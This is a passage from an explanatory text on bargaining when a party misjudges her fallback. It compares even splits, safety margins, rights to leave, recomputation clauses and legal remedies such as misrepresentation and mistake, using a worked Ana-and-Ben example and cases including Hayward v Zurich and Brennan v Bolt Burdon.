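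We try each rule on cases A, B and C. Ana believes her fallback is 10, 30 and 50 in these cases, but it is really 30, 60 and 85. Ben's fallback is always 20. The Nash solution based on her beliefs gives her 45, 55 and 65.

### Terms that ignore the fallbacks

Under the Nash solution, lowering Ana's estimate of her disagreement payoff by one unit moves half a unit to Ben. The simplest protection is to split the 100 evenly, whatever Ana and Ben believe, so that a mediator that favours Ben cannot improve his terms by making Ana more pessimistic.

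Ignoring fallbacks may be less crude than it seems, even though the best-known solutions all respond to them. Van Damme and Lang's theorem on private fallbacks shows that a mediator often cannot respond to fallbacks without giving the parties a reason to lie or losing agreements. If the frontier is straight and every combination of fallbacks is possible, an efficient mechanism (a procedure that turns the parties' reports into an outcome) can make honesty an equilibrium only if each party's expected payoff is the same whatever its fallback.

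The proof is short when the fallbacks are statistically independent. Suppose Ana's fallback is either 10 or 30, and the mediator's rule gives her an average, over Ben's possible reports, of 50 if she reports 10 and 55 if she reports 30. Because the fallbacks are independent, these averages are the same whichever fallback Ana has. She never receives her fallback, because the mechanism always produces an agreement. If her fallback is 10, she therefore prefers to report 30. She will be honest whichever fallback she has only if both reports bring the same average. This argument works for any number of parties and any shape of frontier.

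If the fallbacks are correlated, Ana expects different reports from Ben when her fallback is 10 than when it is 30, so the same report from her can be worth different amounts in the two cases. For a straight frontier, van Damme and Lang treat the mechanism as a game in which each party chooses what to report. The shares always add up to 100, so one party gains only what the other loses. Ana can secure some amount v on average by choosing her report at random in the right proportions, and Ben can likewise secure 100 − v. Honesty must therefore bring Ana at least v, whatever her fallback. If it brought her more than v for some fallback, her overall average would exceed v and Ben's would fall below the 100 − v he can secure, so honesty must bring her exactly v whatever her fallback.

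Van Damme and Lang illustrate the result with a dollar that can go to only one of two players. If the players cannot agree on a lottery for it, each gets 25 cents. When attitudes to risk are known, the standard solutions give a risk-averse player better odds, because a sure 25 cents is worth more to that player. If these attitudes are private and everyone knows that both players prefer a fair coin toss to the 25 cents, a rule that is efficient and treats the players alike must use the coin toss.

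The theorem fails if the mediator can rule out some combinations of reports. Suppose it knows that either Ana or Ben has a fallback of 60 and the other has 30, but not who has which. It can give 65 to whoever reports 60 and 35 to the other, and call off the talks if the reports match. A party with 30 who claims 60 then gets 30 instead of 35, and a party with 60 who claims 30 gets 60 instead of 65. Both therefore do better by reporting honestly, and the terms reflect their actual fallbacks. However, an honest mistake can also end the talks. If Ana has 60 but believes she has 30, both parties report 30 and they lose the deal.

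A mediator that insists on equal gains has a worse problem. If Ana's expected gain must be the same whatever her fallback, her expected payoff must rise by one unit for each unit her fallback rises. She would then always exaggerate her fallback, unless a higher report made disagreement more likely. Van Damme and Lang prove that when private fallbacks are independent, a rule that always equalises expected gains ends in disagreement, except possibly when both parties have their lowest possible fallback.

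Their theorem is about parties who know their fallbacks, but the argument for independent fallbacks also applies when a party is wrong about its own. If an agreement is certain, Ana never receives her fallback, whether she is right about it or not. Her belief matters only if it changes what she reports, and under a fixed split she reports nothing. Van Damme and Lang point out that a fixed split also spares the parties from revealing sensitive information.

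Keeping a belief private can protect a pessimist too. Suppose a mediator that favours Ben knows only that Ana's believed fallback is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50. To guarantee a deal, it has to offer her 50, even when she would have taken 10. The protection is incomplete because the mediator may prefer to risk losing the deal. Offering 50 leaves Ben with 50, while offering 30 succeeds two times in three and brings him 53.3 on average, including the times when he gets his fallback.

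A fixed split does not protect Ana when her true fallback is higher than her share. In case B, she accepts 50 and gives up a fallback worth 60. In case C, she is just willing to accept 50 and gives up a fallback worth 85. Her belief no longer affects the terms, but it still determines whether she signs, so a mediator rewarded for each agreement would still benefit from her pessimism. If she knew the truth in case B, she would refuse the even split, and the parties would lose a surplus of 20.

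A fixed split removes the reward for changing Ana's belief only if the parties agree on the split beforehand or the mediator has to use the same one for everybody. Otherwise, a mediator that learns Ana believes her fallback is 10 can give her 10 and the other party 90, and call that a fixed split.

### A margin for the highest possible fallback

A mediator who doesn't know Ana's true fallback can still make sure she gets at least that much, provided the mediator knows how high it could be. The mediator gives each party at least the highest value their fallback could have. This is possible only if those highest values add up to no more than the total being divided.

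Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100. Ana's fallback is somewhere between 10 and 30, and Ben's is 20. Any division that gives Ana between 30 and 80 leaves both with at least their fallback. Suppose the mediator first gives each party their highest possible fallback, 30 for Ana and 20 for Ben, then splits the remaining 50 equally. Ana gets 55 and Ben gets 45, whether she believes her fallback is 10, 20 or 30.

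If Ana's fallback could be anywhere from 10 to 85, the two parties' highest possible fallbacks add up to 105, so no division of 100 is guaranteed to cover both. The mediator could advise against a deal, which is right if Ana's fallback is 85 but wastes a surplus of 50 if it is 30. The mediator could instead promise only that a division will probably cover her fallback. If every value in her range is equally likely, giving Ana 75 and Ben 25 has about an 87% chance of doing so, though it leaves Ben only 5 more than his fallback.

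Asking the parties for more information doesn't necessarily help. Van Damme and Lang consider cases where agreement is always worthwhile, but no single division is better for both parties than every possible pair of fallbacks. In these cases, if the frontier is straight, no mechanism that reaches an efficient agreement after every pair of reports can be individually rational. Such a mechanism gives each party the same expected share whatever its fallback, so that share would have to be at least as large as the party's highest possible fallback. In the example with fallbacks of 30 and 60, there is always a surplus of 10, but a fixed division would have to give each party 60. The mediator could avoid this problem only by threatening to call off the talks.

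Dividing the remainder equally is the same as using the Nash solution with the top of each range as the disagreement point. The guarantee can therefore hold even if a range misses the true fallback by some distance. In case B, Ana might say her fallback is between 20 and 40 when it is 60. The mediator would then give her 40 plus half of the remaining 40, or 60. As with any error under the Nash solution, if Ben's figure is correct, the guarantee holds as long as the top of Ana's range falls short of her true fallback by no more than the true surplus.

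The margin comes out of the other party's share. If Ana's range is 10 to 60, she gets 70 and Ben gets 30. If her true fallback is 10, Ben would have received 55 under correct beliefs, so protecting her reduces his share by 25. She also has a reason to exaggerate, because each unit she adds to the top of her range earns her half a unit. A mediator that favours Ben has a reason to understate the top. The range should therefore come from evidence that neither side controls, such as the pay records in the German and Danish experiments. The mediator needs to know what people at the upper end received, so an average is not enough.

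Margins also become harder to fit as a group grows. Suppose five people are dividing 100, and each has a true fallback of 15 that could have been as high as 25. Their true fallbacks total 75, but margins that guarantee each person 25 would require 125.

### Leaving or recomputing once the truth is known

Ana may learn her true fallback only after she has signed. The agreement could let her leave or require the mediator to recalculate the terms. In case B, she has signed for 55 and discovers that her fallback is 60. Leaving gives her 60, while recalculating gives her 70, the amount she would have received with a correct belief. Ben also prefers recalculating, because it gives him 30, and he gets only 20 if she leaves.

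Fallbacks do not always last, though. Another employer may have filled the job while Ana was working under the agreement. The table shows what Ana and Ben receive if her fallback has fallen to 40 by the time she learns that it was 60.

| | Her fallback is still 60 | Her fallback has fallen to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the agreement | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |
| She leaves | 60 and 20 | 40 and 20 |
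| Recompute with her present fallback | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 |
| Recompute with her fallback at signing | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |

A right to leave doesn't help her once her fallback has dropped below the 55 she already has. A recomputation clause still helps, but it must state which date's fallback to use. If it uses her fallback at the time of recomputation, Ben keeps part of what he gained from her mistake, and he keeps more the longer she takes to find out. Using her fallback at signing avoids this. In case C, even that may not be enough if her alternative of 85 has disappeared, because Ben can pay her at most 80 without falling below his own fallback.

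Recomputation also reduces what Ben can gain by misleading Ana. In case B, he gets 30 if she knows the truth and 45 if she doesn't. If the mediator is certain to find the truth and recompute from the fallback at signing, he gains nothing. If the truth comes out only half the time, he still gains 7.5 on average. To remove that gain, the clause would also have to charge him 15 whenever someone finds that he misled her.

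A right to leave may deter Ben from misleading Ana more than recomputation does, even though it gives her less. If she leaves when she learns the truth, he gets only 20, so misleading her makes him worse off on average if the truth comes out more than 60% of the time. But the right deters him only if she would actually leave. If he can keep her by matching the 60 she would get by leaving, he still has 40, which is more than the 30 he would get by being honest.

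Clauses that allow the terms to be reopened make an agreement less final. Suppose Ben relies on getting 45 and spends 15 on preparations that he can't recover. If the mediator then reduces his share to 30 to correct Ana's terms, he is left with 15, which is less than the fallback he was guaranteed, even though he may have done nothing wrong. A deadline for reopening the terms would limit this risk, but mistakes discovered later would go uncorrected.

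A clause should also distinguish mistakes from bad luck. In an earlier example, Ana correctly thought that she had a three in eight chance of getting 80 elsewhere and would otherwise get nothing, and she signed for 55. If she could leave whenever the 80 turned up, she would average about 64 and Ben about 36. Ben would want better terms in return for giving her that option. The mediator should therefore recompute only if her estimate was wrong when she signed, regardless of how the gamble turned out.

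Rights to leave are common. In *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel observe that most labour contracts allow employees to quit, while employers generally have less freedom to replace them. But in the model with vetoes described earlier, Compte and Jehiel find that such rights make some inefficiency inevitable if private information is dispersed, whatever the correlation between the parties' outside options.

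Van Damme and Lang raise a related problem for rules that let some worthwhile deals fail in order to keep the parties honest. Once the talks have failed, both parties can see that they would gain by reopening them. If they expect to do so, the threat of failure no longer keeps them honest.

### When the law lets a party undo an agreement

Even if an agreement has no such clause, a court may let a party out of it. The clearest ground is misrepresentation, a false statement that leads someone to agree. In *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), the UK Supreme Court said that a claimant alleging deceit must prove that the other side made a "materially false representation" to influence the claimant, and that the claimant acted on it and lost by doing so.

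Colin Hayward hurt his back at work in 1998, and his employer admitted most of the liability. He claimed about £419,000. The employer's insurer, Zurich, had video evidence that he was exaggerating, but it settled in 2003 for £134,973, shortly before a trial over the amount. Two years later, his neighbours reported that he had recovered at least a year before the settlement. Zurich sued, and the trial judge set the settlement aside and assessed the damages at £14,720. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because Zurich had suspected fraud when it settled. The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision.

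Zurich's fallback was to let a court decide the damages. Its staff did not fully believe Hayward, but they saw a real risk that a judge would. The Supreme Court held that a misled party doesn't have to prove that it believed the lie, only that the lie influenced its decision to settle. Zurich may have judged its fallback correctly, because a court in 2003 might have accepted Hayward's story and awarded him more. The trial judge compared the settlement with what Hayward deserved on the true facts. A court can therefore use a benchmark that is more favorable to the misled party than its actual fallback.

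The judge cancelled the settlement, worked out the proper sum, and ordered Hayward to repay £97,780 plus interest. The Supreme Court gave its decision almost 13 years after the settlement. Lord Clarke agreed that encouraging settlements is important, but did not think this justified letting Hayward keep money he had obtained by fraud.

American contract law has a similar rule. According to a law lecture on Amara, section 164 of the Restatement, an influential summary of that law, makes a contract voidable if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced it, so the misled party can choose whether to cancel. CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a teaching text, gives the example of a bookseller who knowingly sells a third edition as a first. The buyer can cancel the sale, or keep the book and perhaps sue for damages. Damages would matter to Ana if her fallback had dropped to 40, because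 cancelling would then leave her worse off than keeping the 55.

According to the lecture, a customer also cannot sue over a salesman's prediction, because it is not an assertion of fact. This limits the protection for fallbacks, because statements about them are often predictions. Ben misstates a fact if he tells Ana that a competitor has stopped hiring when it has not, but she may have no claim if he tells her that she probably wouldn't like it there. Keeping quiet about her mistake is not a false statement either, although a party may sometimes have a separate duty to disclose what it knows.

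Mistake is a second ground for undoing a contract. Hoffer (2024), in *Misrepresentation*, argues that mistake and misrepresentation overlap in American law, because a party that believes a misrepresentation is also mistaken. Either can lead a court to cancel the contract and order the parties to return what they received. Hoffer thinks the test and the remedy should be the same for both unless there was fraud.

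English courts offer little help to someone who settles because of an honest mistake about a legal claim. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Brennan v Bolt Burdon (A Firm) and Others* (2004). Margaret Brennan sued her landlord, Islington council, over carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, along with two firms of solicitors that had represented her. The firms persuaded a court that her claim had reached them too late under the rules on service. The council's solicitor then asked hers to drop the claim against the council as well. Her solicitor thought she had "no option" and agreed, provided that she did not have to pay the council's costs. Less than five months later, the Court of Appeal reinterpreted the rules, and her claim turned out to have been in time.

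Like Ana, Brennan had a better fallback than her side believed. In *Brennan v Burdon & Ors* (2003), the High Court treated the settlement as invalid because of the mistake, but the Court of Appeal upheld the settlement in *Brennan v Bolt Burdon and Others*. The Court of Appeal said that a mistake can invalidate a contract only if it makes performance impossible, and that the court should not reopen settlements because of later changes in the law, except for some truly exceptional reason. A mistake about a fallback would rarely make performance impossible, since Ana can carry out her agreement with Ben even if she had a better alternative.

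A more recent English case, *Elston v King* (2020), also concerned a settlement based on a view of the law that a court later overturned. Goudie (2020) reports in *Restitution/Compromise Agreement/Mistake* that the judge observed that parties to a settlement start from different views and find terms both can accept without deciding who is right. The judge also distinguished a mistake from a misprediction. Allen & Overy's *A misprediction is not a mistake* concludes that courts will probably reopen a closed deal after a change in the law only if the parties expressly provided for it. A party that wants protection from an honest error about its fallback should therefore ask for a recomputation clause before signing.

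Independent advice can prevent the error. Guildhall Chambers' *The Construction of Compromise Agreements* (2005) describes a worker who lost an arm in an accident in Dubai. He accepted a paltry sum under a local statute and signed a form giving up all his claims. Nobody had told him that he might also have a claim at common law. In Lord Denning's view, the worker had not truly agreed to give up a claim that no one had thought of, so he could still pursue it. An independent lawyer could have told him about the claim before he signed.

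But advice may also be wrong, and it can make an agreement harder to undo. Brennan had a solicitor and two barristers. The senior barrister thought that a court had misread the rules, but saw only a small chance of winning an appeal. A party who settles after hearing such advice looks more like someone who took a known risk than someone who didn't know of the alternative. An adviser would be most useful to Ana before she signs, to find alternatives she has overlooked and estimate how much the best of them could be worth. The mediator could then use that estimate as the top of her range.

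### The three cases under each rule

The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second. It assumes that she learns the truth before her fallback changes, and that she leaves or cancels only if doing so makes her better off. The first safety margin uses a range that ends exactly at her true fallback. The legal outcomes leave out damages and the cost of going to court.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
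|---|---|---|---|
| True fallbacks | 30 and 20 | 60 and 20 | 85 and 20 |
| Nash solution on her beliefs | 45 and 55 | 55 and 45 | 65 and 35 |
| Even split | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Safety margin, accurate top | 55 and 45 | 70 and 30 | 85 and 20 (no deal) |
| Safety margin, range of 10 to 85 | 30 and 20 (no deal) | 60 and 20 (no deal) | 85 and 20 (no deal) |
| Right to leave | 45 and 55 | 60 and 20 | 85 and 20 |
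| Recomputation | 55 and 45 | 70 and 30 | 85 and 20 (deal ends) |
| Law, honest mistake | 45 and 55 | 55 and 45 | 65 and 35 |
| Law, Ben misled her | 45 and 55 | 60 and 20 | 85 and 20 |

Recomputation and an accurate safety margin both give Ana what she would have received with correct beliefs. To set a margin, the mediator needs good information before anyone signs, and if the range is too wide, the parties lose worthwhile deals in cases A and B. With recomputation, the mediator can get that information after signing, but Ben has to accept terms that may change.

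An even split with a right to leave requires no estimate of Ana's fallback at signing. If Ben may match what she could get elsewhere, Ana and Ben get 50 and 50 in case A, 60 and 40 in case B, and 85 and 20 in case C, where she leaves. The outside option principle predicts the same terms for patient bargainers who know their outside options. The arrangement still depends on Ana learning her true fallback in time. If her fallback in case B has already fallen to 40 when she learns that she could have had 60, she will stay with the 50.
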